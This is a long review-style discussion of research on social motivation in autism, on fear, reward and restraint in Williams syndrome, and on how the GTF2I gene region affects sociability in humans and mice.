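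### Whether weak reward comes first

Even if brain scans of people aged seven and over found a reliable difference in social reward in autism, they couldn't show whether it caused social difficulty or resulted from it. A child whose attempts to join in keep failing might come to find other children less rewarding, and Unruh and Mosconi include a feedback loop of this kind in their model of autism.

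Chevallier and colleagues base their argument on timing, because researchers have found unusual attention to people at about six months in infants who later had autism, well before anyone has found a problem with cognitive empathy. But as they acknowledge, nobody had given these infants a suitable test of cognitive empathy. The infant studies also measured looking, and an infant might look at people less for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. *Development of the Stanford Social Dimensions Scale* points out that establishing the direction of cause and effect will require studies that follow children over time.

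Their other main argument is that autistic people do better on tests of social understanding when they have a reason to pay attention. For example, some autistic adults do not spontaneously anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, but answer correctly when an experimenter asks them. Autistic children who rarely follow another person's gaze will do so when it helps them solve a task.

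This is good evidence that some autistic people have social skills they don't always use. But it fits poorly with the rest of the chain, because an instruction shouldn't immediately restore skills left weak by years of missed practice. Either these people learned the skills despite looking at others less, or the tests are easier than everyday social life.

Treatment could test the theory more directly. Chevallier and colleagues considered the hormone oxytocin promising because it makes social cues more noticeable, but according to *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, several studies have since found no benefit or even negative effects. These results are only weak evidence against the theory, since oxytocin might be a poor way to increase social reward.

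### Behaviour that looks like indifference

Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, dispute the theory's starting point, that autistic people have low social interest. Many of the theory's supporters infer this from behaviour such as avoiding eye contact, rarely pointing things out to others, making repetitive movements and repeating other people's words. Jaswal and Akhtar argue that each of these can have another cause. They draw a comparison with Parkinson's disease, which can make people speak slowly and repeat themselves. Someone who didn't know about the disease might think they were bored with the conversation.

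Wrongly assuming that an autistic person is uninterested in other people can also make that person withdraw. Suppose an autistic boy never looks at his teacher, and she concludes that he would rather be alone. She talks to him less, he gives up trying to talk to her, and she takes this as confirmation. Jaswal and Akhtar therefore think that social motivation depends on how others respond, and that it is wrong to treat it as something that exists only inside one person.

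Jaswal and Akhtar's most direct evidence is what autistic people say about themselves. Owen Suskind, an autistic man they quote, says that autistic people "want what everyone else wants" but sometimes don't know how to connect with others. Psychologists have warned against taking such reports at face value, whether they come from autistic or non-autistic people. Jaswal and Akhtar reply that we normally believe people who say they would like friends, and that it would be perverse to make an exception for autistic people.

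This testimony is strong evidence against a theory about nearly all autistic people, because many of them sincerely contradict it. It can't show how common the desire for company is, because people who write memoirs or speak in public may be unusually keen to connect. It also doesn't rule out weaker reward. Someone could want friends but get little pleasure from an ordinary conversation, just as plenty of people want to be fit but don't enjoy running. Jaswal and Akhtar accept that autistic people may process rewards differently, citing a 2018 review by Bottini and the meta-analysis of brain imaging. They deny only that unusual behaviour is enough to show a lack of interest.

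The research on friendship has the same difficulty. In a study that Chevallier and colleagues cite, half of the autistic adults reported having no particular friends, but this could result from rejection as easily as from preference. Loneliness is more informative, because it depends on the difference between the company a person has and the company they want. Someone who has no friends and isn't lonely may well have a weak drive for affiliation.

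Findings on loneliness in autism conflict. Chevallier and colleagues cite one study in which autistic people did not report greater loneliness, and another in which their loneliness had little to do with how much social contact they had. *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder and Autism Spectrum* cites evidence that autistic children do tend to feel lonely, and that many of them develop depression. Both might be true of different people. A weak link between loneliness and social contact also doesn't necessarily indicate indifference, since a child can spend all day among classmates and consider none of them a friend.

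### Ignoring eyes or avoiding them

Chevallier and colleagues attribute autistic people's low eye contact to a lack of interest. But many autistic people describe eye contact as unpleasant or even painful, and some say it interferes with listening. Jaswal and Akhtar quote one who says, "I can hear a person better if I don't look at their face."

A child who finds eye contact distressing should quickly look away after meeting someone's eyes, whereas an indifferent child has no particular reason to. In 2017, Moriuchi and colleagues tested this by drawing two-year-olds' gaze to the eyes of a person in a video. The autistic toddlers looked away no faster than the others and didn't avoid the eyes more when the person was more engaging, which favours the indifference explanation.

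The same year, Hadjikhani and colleagues reported a brain-imaging experiment that favours the discomfort explanation. They showed participants faces with a mark that kept the participants' gaze on the eyes. The autistic participants had unusually strong activity in the route below the cortex, which includes the amygdala and may also help newborns find faces. This fits the idea that eye contact is too arousing for autistic people, although amygdala activity can increase for many reasons and isn't a direct measure of distress.

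These results would be compatible if discomfort developed after the age of two, or if some autistic people were indifferent to eyes and others disliked them. Neither toddlers nor the adults who describe eye contact as painful can tell us how it feels at two. The setting may also matter. In the meta-analysis by Hedger and colleagues, the gap in looking was smallest, at 0.29, when the person on screen addressed the viewer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if eye contact were uncomfortable. But a person in a video doesn't expect an answer, and in the live study of infants described in the previous section, the gap was widest when an adult spoke to them or tickled them.

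It's also unclear whether looking at eyes more would help. Jaswal and Akhtar point out that when autistic adolescents watched clips from *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, the time they spent looking at the actors' eyes had no relation to their social competence. Those who looked more at mouths were more competent, perhaps because they found speech easier to interpret. People can also show interest in ways other than eye contact. Gusii mothers in Kenya touch their ten-month-olds more than they look at them, while American mothers mostly look, but we don't conclude that Gusii mothers are less interested in their babies.

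### The double empathy problem

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, named a related objection the double empathy problem in 2012. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both contribute to the failure, but people usually blame it on autism. For example, an autistic woman may miss a hint that her colleague wants to leave, and the colleague may just as easily mistake her flat tone of voice for boredom.

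If Milton is right, autistic people should understand each other better than they understand non-autistic people. In 2020, Crompton and colleagues tested this by telling one person a story, which that person retold to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more of it.

Supporters of the double empathy problem have relied heavily on this result, but Crompton's team failed to replicate it in a much larger follow-up in 2025, finding no significant difference between mixed chains and the others. Mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people therefore doesn't seem to harm this sort of communication much. But the autistic chains again did about as well as the non-autistic ones, which would be surprising if autistic people were generally poor at communicating.

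Neither experiment provides much evidence about social reward. Retelling a story at a researcher's request takes some skill, but it doesn't require wanting company. A friendly conversation can also go badly even when both people remember what the other said. More relevant tests would measure how much autistic people enjoy being with other autistic people and whether they seek them out.

### Autistic people with strong social motivation

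Chevallier and colleagues themselves doubted that the theory covered all autistic people. Clinicians have long described some autistic people as aloof, others as passive and others as "active but odd", meaning that they approach people in unusual ways. The active-but-odd group seems to have genuine social motivation, so Chevallier and colleagues left open whether the theory applied to it.

A theory about a subgroup would fit the evidence better. It would explain why the average differences are modest, and why some autistic people say they crave friendship while others seem content without it. Training that rewards autistic children for social behaviour works well for some, but Kohls, Chevallier and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Social ‘wanting’ dysfunction in autism* that a substantial number don't benefit. A subgroup theory might also help explain this difference.

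So far, though, this is mostly a way of accommodating awkward results. To test it, researchers would need to identify the subgroup without relying on the behaviour they want to explain, and the usual measures are not good enough. *Autistic Traits and Psychosocial Predictors of Depressive Symptoms* notes that questionnaires tend to mix items about orienting, seeking and maintaining. Measures of brain activity haven't provided a substitute yet. If weak reward responses caused social difficulties, people with more autistic traits should have had weaker responses, but Baumeister and colleagues found no such relationship, even within the autistic group.

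Genetic syndromes provide a different kind of evidence that people can have autistic traits without low social motivation. Jenner, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes*, describe people with Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome who have repetitive behaviour and difficulties with social communication similar to those in autism, but comparatively high social motivation. In Williams syndrome, 30% to 35% of people score in the autism range on a standard assessment, despite their strong attraction to others. Some of these scores may reflect features of Williams syndrome itself, such as difficulties with gesture and imagination, so it's debatable whether all of these people should also be diagnosed with autism. Either way, they show that someone can be very eager for company and still have many of the social difficulties that the theory attributes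 to a lack of interest.

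## Fear of strangers and attraction to people in Williams syndrome

A child with Williams syndrome might approach strangers because she finds them especially rewarding, because they don't frighten her, or because she can't stop herself. So although people with the condition seem to want company more than anyone else does, approaching strangers doesn't prove that Williams syndrome is the reverse of autism as the social motivation theory describes it.

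The evidence suggests that people with Williams syndrome have less social fear than most people and find social contact more rewarding, although nearly all the evidence comes from groups of 25 or fewer. It is harder to tell how much poor self-control contributes.

### Friendly but anxious

An observational study cited in *Social brain development in Williams syndrome* (Haas and Reiss, 2012) found that children with Williams syndrome are more willing to approach strangers than typically developing children are. *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* reports that people with the condition also look at faces for longer.

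People with Williams syndrome have a strong interest in other people but a much weaker understanding of them. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* describes a study in which parents rated only 5% of the children as unimpaired in social understanding. People with the syndrome can match photographs of faces that express the same emotion. But Foti, Costanzo and colleagues (2024) report in *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* that most studies find they have trouble with false beliefs, such as working out where someone will look for a toy that another person has secretly moved.

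People with Williams syndrome are also often anxious. Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues (2005), in *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome*, cite research in which 57% worried excessively and 96% had symptoms of a specific phobia, an intense fear of a particular thing or situation. Most of this anxiety isn't about people, but six of the 21 families interviewed for *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* described social anxiety. One girl enjoyed her birthday party until she suddenly burst into tears and went upstairs. She sounds more overwhelmed by the crowd than wary of strangers.

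### Why approach alone is ambiguous

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome. If they have little social fear, they should react weakly to threatening people but normally to friendly ones. If they find people unusually rewarding, a smile should motivate them more than it does others, while their reactions to threats should be normal. The third explanation, weak inhibition, assumes that most people have some urge to approach others and that the frontal lobes hold it back. If this restraint is weak in people with Williams syndrome, they should recognise who looks unsafe but approach them anyway.

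Suppose a child approaches a stranger whenever the reward she expects is greater than her fear and restraint combined. The table gives invented values for four children.

| Child | Reward | Fear | Restraint | Reward − fear − restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Low social fear | 6 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| High social reward | 10 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Weak restraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 |

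The typical child stays away and the other three approach. Measuring how eagerly those three approach wouldn't distinguish them, because they all have the same total.

To tell social reward, social fear and restraint apart, a researcher needs situations in which only one of them matters. In one game, a child could press a button to keep watching a video of a trusted friend. There is nothing to fear or resist, so the child with high social reward should press the most. In a second game, the child could press a button to remove a picture of a stranger. The researcher would measure how much more she presses when the stranger is angry than when he is calm, because this cancels out any general liking for faces. The child with low social fear should press only a little more for the angry stranger. A third game, in which the child must sometimes hold back from pressing, would test restraint. The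 researcher should also run versions with toys and spiders, to check that any difference is specific to people.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design.

### Judging strangers from photographs

Researchers often show people photographs of strangers and ask how much they would like to talk to each one. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* cites two studies in which people with Williams syndrome rated unfamiliar faces as more approachable than other people of their age did. It also cites a study in which those with the syndrome more often chose to approach untrustworthy faces. The patient S.M. also judges strangers too favourably.

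In *Williams syndrome hypersociability*, Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues (2011) showed 60 photographs of happy, neutral, sad, angry and scared faces to 15 people with Williams syndrome, 15 typical people of the same age and 15 younger children of the same mental age. The groups' ratings of how approachable the faces looked did not differ significantly for any expression. An earlier study by Frigerio and colleagues found that people with Williams syndrome rated happy faces as more approachable than the comparison groups did, but negative faces as less approachable.

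The choice of photographs may explain part of the conflict. The two studies with high ratings used natural expressions, while the other two used clear emotions. People with Williams syndrome might avoid obviously angry strangers but treat everyone else as approachable. Low social fear alone can't easily explain Frigerio's result, because it should make angry faces seem more approachable, not less. A stronger attraction to smiles at least explains the ratings of happy faces. Capitão and colleagues suggest that people with the condition can tell whom to avoid but don't act on it, which would fit weak restraint.

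Capitão's team also asked participants to name the expressions. The Williams syndrome group recognised 63% of the scared faces, compared with 91% for people of the same age and 85% for the younger children. The group recognised angry faces about as well as the others did. An angry face is a more direct warning than a scared one, because a scared person is usually afraid of something other than the viewer. But the group also wrongly called other faces angry more often than the comparison groups did, so a tendency to answer "angry" when unsure could have raised its score on angry faces.

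### The amygdala's response to threats and smiles

Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned 13 people with Williams syndrome while they matched pictures of angry or frightened faces, and then of threatening scenes. The participants had normal intelligence, which is rare in the syndrome, so the researchers could compare them with people of the same age, sex and IQ. Their amygdalas responded less to the faces and more to the scenes than those of the comparison group. This matches the syndrome's combination of low social fear and high non-social anxiety, which a generally underactive amygdala couldn't produce.

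Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues point out that monkeys can have the opposite pattern. When researchers destroyed the amygdala in monkeys soon after birth, the animals had more social fear than usual and less non-social fear. Together, the two cases resemble a double dissociation between social and non-social fear, though they involve different species and very different kinds of damage. The monkey results also make it hard to argue that social fear simply comes from the amygdala, since losing it early seems to have made the monkeys more afraid of each other.

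This experiment used only threatening faces, so the amygdala might have responded weakly to any face. Haas, Mills and colleagues also showed people smiles in *Genetic influences on sociability* (2009). According to Medical Xpress' *Sociability traced to particular region of brain* (2009), parts of the amygdala responded more strongly to positive expressions in people with Williams syndrome than in typical people or people with other developmental delays. Their amygdala response to fearful faces was weaker than typical people's.

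This is probably the best evidence that both reward and fear are unusual in Williams syndrome, because a uniformly weaker or stronger response to faces can't explain it. It isn't conclusive, because the amygdala responds to rewards as well as threats, and results vary between studies. In *Amygdala response to faces parallels social behavior in Williams syndrome* (2009), the amygdala didn't activate in participants with Williams syndrome while they told faces apart, although it did in both comparison groups.

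In *Individual differences in social behavior predict amygdala response to fearful facial expressions*, Haas, Hoeft and colleagues (2010) scanned twelve adults with Williams syndrome while they looked at faces, and asked their parents to fill in a questionnaire about how sociable they were. Those with the weakest amygdala response to fearful faces, compared with neutral ones, had the strongest tendency to approach strangers, with a correlation of −0.89.

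That figure is almost certainly too high. It comes from the single point in the amygdala where the correlation was strongest, and choosing the strongest of many points favours those where chance has exaggerated the relationship. The test of rival explanations was also weak. Emotional and empathic sociability had a correlation of about 0.7 with the response to emotional faces at the point where the correlation was strongest, but with only 12 people even this wasn't statistically significant. Haas and colleagues also combined happy and fearful faces in that test, so they didn't check whether the most sociable people responded most to smiles.

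Haas and colleagues cite a study of the general population in which the amygdala response to happy faces differed between extraverts and less outgoing people, but extraversion had no relationship with the response to fearful faces. Ordinary differences in sociability might therefore depend more on reward, while the extreme friendliness of people with Williams syndrome might depend more on a lack of fear. Researchers would need to test both groups in the same way to find out. Vanderbilt University's *Focus of fear in Williams syndrome* (2011) raises the question of whether the unusual amygdala activity is specific to the syndrome or also occurs in other people with similar temperaments.

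### Noticing fear and reacting to it

People with Williams syndrome react weakly to fearful faces, but they do seem to notice them. Hirai, Muramatsu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, with 13 people in each of three groups. Participants had to find either one fearful face among neutral ones or one neutral face among fearful ones. Typical people find the fearful face faster because it stands out. The participants with Williams syndrome were slower than typical people of their age at both tasks, but they had the same advantage for fearful faces and also looked at them sooner.

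So people with Williams syndrome do notice fear. This doesn't refute the social fear explanation, because S.M. can also detect fearful faces quickly despite her amygdala damage. It suggests the difference arises after detection, when people work out what an expression means or react to it.

Measures of bodily arousal could show whether the reaction itself is weak, but Järvinen and Bellugi found few studies, with mixed results. In one, the pupils of people with Williams syndrome dilated less than usual at negative expressions, which fits low social fear. In another, their skin responses didn't decline the way other people's do as they saw more faces. Faces may therefore stay new to them for longer, which could help explain why they keep seeking people out. But in a third study, their arousal rose as usual when they saw a live face and didn't rise when they saw one on video. This is a problem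 because most of these experiments used photographs or videos.

### Racial and gender stereotypes

If social fear contributes to racial prejudice, people with little social fear should be less prejudiced. Santos and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 20 children with Williams syndrome and 20 others matched for IQ and sex. The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome precludes racial bias, study finds* reports that the children chose between cartoon people, for example by saying whether a black girl or a white girl was friendly. The comparison children gave the racially biased answer 83% of the time and the children with Williams syndrome 63%, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. On questions about gender, such as whether a boy or a girl owned four dolls, both groups gave the stereotyped answer more than 90% of the time.

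The gender questions show that the children with Williams syndrome understood the test and had learned some stereotypes. But this single dissociation doesn't prove that racial bias has a separate source, because gender stereotypes may be easier to learn.

A score of 63% doesn't prove there is no bias either, especially with only 20 children. The Transmitter also quotes the psychologist David Amodio, who says that many processes other than fear could produce the same pattern, and that people without a healthy amygdala can still have negative racial attitudes. National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear* quotes a critic who says the test may partly measure which stereotypes children know rather than which they hold. The experiment's evidence that the bias is weaker in Williams syndrome is stronger than its evidence that a lack of fear is the reason.

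### Learning from a smile

Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023), in *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, tested social reward more directly. Participants repeatedly chose between two balloons and had to work out which was better. One won two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A win brought an animation of a smiling woman in one round and a pile of gold coins in the other. A loss always brought the letter X.

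| Group | Better balloon chosen, smiles (%) | Better balloon chosen, coins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome (25 people) | 63 | 59 |
| Other intellectual disabilities (24) | 62 | 61 |
| Typical (56) | 66 | 68 |

Only the Williams syndrome group did significantly better with smiles. They improved by four percentage points and stuck to their choices more consistently. General intellectual disability doesn't explain this, because the group with other disabilities didn't benefit.

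Kleberg and colleagues then fitted a learning model to the choices. In the model, a person has an expected value *V* for each balloon and updates it after every outcome by adding α × (*r* − *V*), where *r* is the value of the outcome and α is the speed of learning. A win has a value of 1 − *w* and a loss has a value of −*w*, so a higher *w* means losses matter more relative to wins. If *w* is 0.7, for example, a loss counts for more than twice as much as a win. People with Williams syndrome had a *w* well above 0.5 in both rounds, but it was lower when they played for smiles, so in the model, smiles made winning matter more compared with losing. The speed of learning didn't change significantly.

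The reward explanation predicts this, although a moving face might also have helped people with Williams syndrome pay attention. Their high sensitivity to losses shows that they don't lack caution in general. Their sensitivity may have little to do with the syndrome, though, because the group with other disabilities was about as sensitive, and within the Williams syndrome group it was unrelated to the severity of anxiety.

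The experiment didn't measure social fear, because every loss was shown by the same letter X. Adding rounds in which a loss brought an angry face would largely fix this. If people with Williams syndrome have both high social reward and low social fear, they should learn unusually well from smiles and unusually badly from angry faces. If only their social reward is high, they should learn normally from angry faces.

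### Weak restraint

Parents often describe something like poor restraint. In *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*, nine of the 21 families reported difficulties with self-control, including hugging other children and not letting go. One mother said she reminds her nine-year-old son every day that he can say hello to a certain girl but mustn't follow her around, because otherwise he forgets and does it again.

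Some evidence from the brain supports this. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, helps people adjust their social behaviour, and damage to it can make them disinhibited. In the scans by Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues, its activity was linked to the amygdala's in typical people but not in those with Williams syndrome. *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* cites a later study that found the nerve fibres between the two regions were less intact than usual.

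But the effect of a missing link is unclear. In typical people, the amygdala was less active when the orbitofrontal cortex was more active. If this means that the cortex suppresses the amygdala, losing the connection should make the amygdala respond more to threatening faces, but in Williams syndrome it responded less. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues caution against drawing such a conclusion from the direction of the link. They suggest that the weak connection may have affected the amygdala during brain development, so low social fear would be a result of the frontal problem rather than an alternative to it.

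Direct tests of restraint in people with Williams syndrome have produced mixed results. Capitão and colleagues asked participants to press a key for most pictures but hold back for one in ten. People with Williams syndrome pressed wrongly no more often than the comparison groups, whether the pictures were letters or faces. However, a study they cite found worse inhibition than participants' general ability would predict, and Hirai and colleagues describe another that found reduced frontal activity during a similar task.

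Capitão and colleagues accept that pressing a key in a quiet room may not resemble meeting a stranger, but their result still makes a general failure of restraint less likely. A failure of restraint only towards people would be harder to rule out, and also harder to distinguish from a very strong urge to approach them.

### Sharing and fairness

Despite their attraction to people, participants with Williams syndrome initially shared about as much as typical children in a study by Foti and colleagues. The researchers compared 17 people with Williams syndrome with 20 typical children of a similar mental age, about six. They gave each participant six sweets to keep or share with an absent child. Each participant then watched an adult give away either five sweets or one, and later watched the other demonstration. After either demonstration, people with Williams syndrome gave more than before,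 while typical children gave less.

Foti and colleagues see this as evidence that social motivation drives generosity. Perhaps the participants with Williams syndrome wanted to please the adult sitting beside them. But everyone first played the game without a demonstration, so the groups may have changed in different ways as they repeated it. The participants with Williams syndrome were also 22 on average, so sweets may have mattered less to them.

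In a second game, an experimenter divided sweets between the participant and a puppet. The participant could accept the division or pull a handle that left both with nothing. People with Williams syndrome rejected offers of one sweet for themselves and four for the puppet more often than equal offers, as the typical children did. Foti and colleagues had expected them to accept these unequal offers, because this would be kind. Strong social motivation evidently doesn't stop people from minding when they get less than someone else.

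People with Williams syndrome may still show more concern than usual when someone is hurt. Foti and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adult pretended to have hurt her knee. Children with Williams syndrome comforted her more than typical children or children with Down syndrome did, but they helped less than typical children when she asked for help folding up a toy tunnel. Folding the tunnel required more thinking and coordination, so they may have been less able to help rather than less willing.

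### Differences within the syndrome and the cost of friendliness

Some people with Williams syndrome don't fit the friendly image. In *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026) reviewed nine studies and concluded that only a subset have the autistic traits mentioned in the previous section. (Four of the people Kleberg and colleagues tested had an autism diagnosis.) Difficulties with conversation were more consistent, including trouble managing topics and adjusting speech to the situation.

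Children with Williams syndrome who approach everyone may still not want to stay with them. Seven of the 21 families in *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* said their child didn't play interactively with other children, and eight said their child often lost interest during play. One boy spoke to nobody at a party but "had a great party". A 15-year-old girl would be delighted when a friend arrived, then abandon her and return to her own interests. If these children find social contact especially rewarding, the reward seems to come more from meeting people than from spending time with them. They may also give up on play because it requires skills that many of them lack.

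Five families reported strong, mutual friendships, but such friendships are unusual among adults with Williams syndrome. In an earlier study of 62 adults with the syndrome, 98% had substantial difficulty making and keeping friends, and two-thirds were socially isolated. Their friendliness also puts them at risk. According to Haas and colleagues, clinical reports often mention parents' fear that a stranger will exploit their child physically or sexually.

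Protecting children from this danger can make them lonelier, because a teenager who might leave with a stranger can't safely go out with friends without an adult. Ten of the 21 families said friendships with typical children had become harder with age, partly because those children had begun going to the park or the swimming pool without adults.

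## The genes behind sociability in Williams syndrome

Nearly everyone with Williams syndrome is missing the same piece of DNA, which gives researchers an unusually good chance of tracing a difference in sociability to particular genes. The evidence suggests that one of the missing genes, *GTF2I*, is an important cause of their friendliness, though probably not the only one. But *GTF2I* regulates many other genes, so even a firm link between it and friendliness would not show how it changes social reward or social fear.

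### Missing and extra copies

People normally have two copies of chromosome 7, one from each parent. In Williams syndrome, one copy lacks a region called 7q11.23, which lies between almost identical stretches of DNA. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes line up and swap sections. If the stretch before the region on one chromosome lines up with the stretch after it on the other, the swap produces one chromosome without the region and another that contains it twice. A child who inherits the chromosome without the region has Williams syndrome, while a child who inherits the one with two copies has three in total, which causes 7q11.23 duplication syndrome.

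People with a duplication of the Williams syndrome region often have delayed speech, while language is a relative strength in Williams syndrome. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues, 2023) describes social anxiety, separation anxiety and frequent autism diagnoses in people with the duplication. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* (Grad, Nir and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also interact less with others and make poor eye contact. A few people have four copies of the region, and their symptoms resemble those of the duplication but are more severe, according to *WBSCR Locus* (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025).

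This suggests that sociability depends on gene dose, the number of copies of the region, with a missing copy and an extra one shifting it in opposite directions. Both changes might disrupt brain development even if the region had no particular role in social behaviour, but there would then be no reason for their social effects to be opposite.

The contrast is only partial, though, because both syndromes can involve intellectual disability, attention problems and non-social anxiety, and autistic traits are common in both. Separation anxiety also isn't a clear opposite of friendliness, since a child who panics when her mother leaves is not indifferent to people. And trouble making herself understood might be enough to make a child anxious around strangers. The case for a dose effect is therefore stronger for social fear than for social reward.

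### People with smaller deletions

About 1% of people with Williams syndrome have a deletion of an unusual size. If one person lacks genes 1 to 20 and is reserved, while another lacks genes 1 to 25 and hugs strangers, genes 21 to 25 are the most likely to explain the difference.

Comparisons of this kind have narrowed the search to one end of the region, which contains *GTF2I* and its neighbour *GTF2IRD1*. Grad and colleagues report that people whose deletions spare *GTF2I* are less socially enthusiastic than those with the usual deletion. According to *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i*, studies of shorter deletions link the gene to changes in social behaviour but not to the syndrome's spatial difficulties or facial features. Deletions usually remove both genes because they lie side by side, but evidence from the few people who lack only one suggests that *GTF2IRD1* contributes more to the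 spatial difficulties and facial features.

Both genes encode transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and increase or decrease the activity of other genes. *GTF2I* is active in tissues throughout the body, and its protein, TFII-I, also limits how much calcium enters cells. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in adult mice the equivalent of *GTF2IRD1* is active mainly in the nervous system, including the retina and part of the inner ear.

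A deletion can affect genes it doesn't remove, which weakens the argument from smaller deletions. Shepelev and colleagues describe a study of cells from people with Williams syndrome in which genes up to 6.5 million DNA letters away from the missing piece were less active than normal. So someone with both copies of a gene might still make too little of its product. People with small deletions also tend to have milder intellectual disability, which could itself change how they treat strangers.

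Another approach is to study common variants of *GTF2I* in people who have the whole region. Crespi and Hurd (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, tested two variants in 488 healthy students. In the main analysis, neither variant was significantly related to social anxiety, social skills or communication separately. But both were related to a score that combined low social anxiety with poor communication (P = 0.005 and 0.007), as is typical of Williams syndrome.

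Crespi and Hurd had predicted this result, but it is weaker than it looks. People with one of the variants nearly always have the other, so the second result adds little to the first. Nobody had checked whether the combined score distinguishes people with Williams syndrome from other people. And studies of a single preselected gene in a few hundred people often fail to replicate.

### How hard mice will work for company

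Mice have a version of nearly the same region, so researchers can remove or add one gene at a time. They write the mouse version of *GTF2I* as *Gtf2i*. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (Martin, Iceberg and Allaf, 2017) compared male mice that had one or three copies of this gene with normal siblings. A mouse could press a lever to open a door and interact with another mouse through a wire grid for 15 seconds. Each reward required three more presses than the one before, and the session ended when the mouse stopped pressing for five minutes. The table gives the average number of presses a mouse made for its last reward.

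| Copies of *Gtf2i* | Presses for last reward | Normal siblings |
|---|---|---|
| One (14 mice) | 46.6 | 23.9 |
| Three (10 mice) | 26.0 | 28.2 |

The mice with one copy would press almost twice as many times as their siblings for company. They also spent 138 seconds nose to nose with a visiting mouse, while their siblings spent 53. These results fit the idea that the mice with one copy find company more rewarding, although a mouse that was less afraid of its partner might also press more.

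Martin and colleagues then added a second lever that delivered sweetened milk. The mice with one copy made a larger share of their presses for company, mostly because they pressed less for milk, 198 times on average against 330 for their siblings. They pressed for company only slightly more, 136 times against 113, so the larger share is weaker confirmation of the earlier result than it seems. The lower number of milk presses does show that they weren't simply more motivated by everything.

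The extra copy didn't reduce social behaviour in any of the tests. Unlike their siblings, the mice with three copies preferred a corner with another mouse in it to an empty one. This counts against the idea that changing *Gtf2i* alone can both raise and lower sociability, but ten mice are too few to rule it out. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests the true difference could be anywhere from 16 fewer presses to 12 more. Mice with three copies also have only about 150% of the normal amount of the protein, and a larger increase might have more effect. Shepelev and colleagues cite another mouse experiment in which raising the gene's activity did disrupt social interaction.

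### Restoring one gene in a mouse that lacks the region

Nygaard and colleagues started with mice that lack one copy of almost the whole region, as people with Williams syndrome do. They crossed these mice with mice that carried extra *Gtf2ird1*, so some of the offspring had the deletion but a normal amount of *Gtf2ird1*. If losing a copy of this gene made the deletion mice sociable, these offspring should have behaved like normal mice.

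Deletion mice with *Gtf2ird1* restored were just as sociable as the other deletion mice. Both groups spent longer than normal mice investigating another mouse, and both worked harder to reach one when they had to poke their nose into a hole to raise a door. Extra *Gtf2ird1* in otherwise normal mice didn't lower social motivation either. The restored gene was working, because it reduced the deletion mice's avoidance of bright light and partly corrected their poor balance. Losing *Gtf2ird1* therefore isn't enough to explain the sociability, though it could still contribute in combination with other genes.

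The deletion mice were also anxious in a way that resembles Williams syndrome. They avoided the middle of an open arena and spent less time than normal mice near an unfamiliar object placed there. With another mouse there instead of the object, the difference was no longer significant. Either other mice didn't frighten them, or company was rewarding enough to outweigh their fear of open spaces.

Evidence from other mice favours *Gtf2i*. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra *Gtf2i* in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, partly normalised the sociability of mice with the full deletion. However, deleting both *Gtf2i* and *Gtf2ird1* has milder effects than the full deletion, so other genes in the deleted region must matter too. Genes outside that region also make a difference. Nygaard's laboratory had previously tested deletion mice from a mixed strain and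 found no increase in sociability on a standard test.

### Too little insulation and too much

The gene might affect social behaviour through myelin, the fatty insulation that helps nerve fibres carry signals quickly. *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome* (2019) describes mice in which researchers deleted both copies of *Gtf2i* only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain. (Mice that lack both copies in every cell die as embryos.) The mice with the forebrain deletion spent more time in close contact with others and were more anxious in open spaces.

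When the researchers measured gene activity in the cortex, they unexpectedly found that 70% of the genes that had become less active were involved in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The cells that make myelin still had *Gtf2i*, so the altered neurons had apparently affected them. The mice had fewer mature myelin-making cells, thinner myelin and slower nerve signals. Clemastine, a drug that promotes myelin, restored the myelin and normalised the behaviour. A drug that improves conduction along nerve fibres also normalised the behaviour. Brain tissue from people with Williams syndrome had thin myelin too, so this looked like a plausible cause of their friendliness.

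The follow-up makes this explanation much less convincing. Levy, Rokach and colleagues (2025), in *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements*, deleted the gene in the myelin-making cells but left it intact in neurons. The myelin became thicker, and signals crossed between the two halves of the brain in 3.9 milliseconds rather than 4.8. The mice's coordination improved, whereas it had worsened in the earlier experiment. Yet these mice were also more sociable, spending 1.82 times as long with another mouse as with an object, compared with 1.49 times for the comparison mice.

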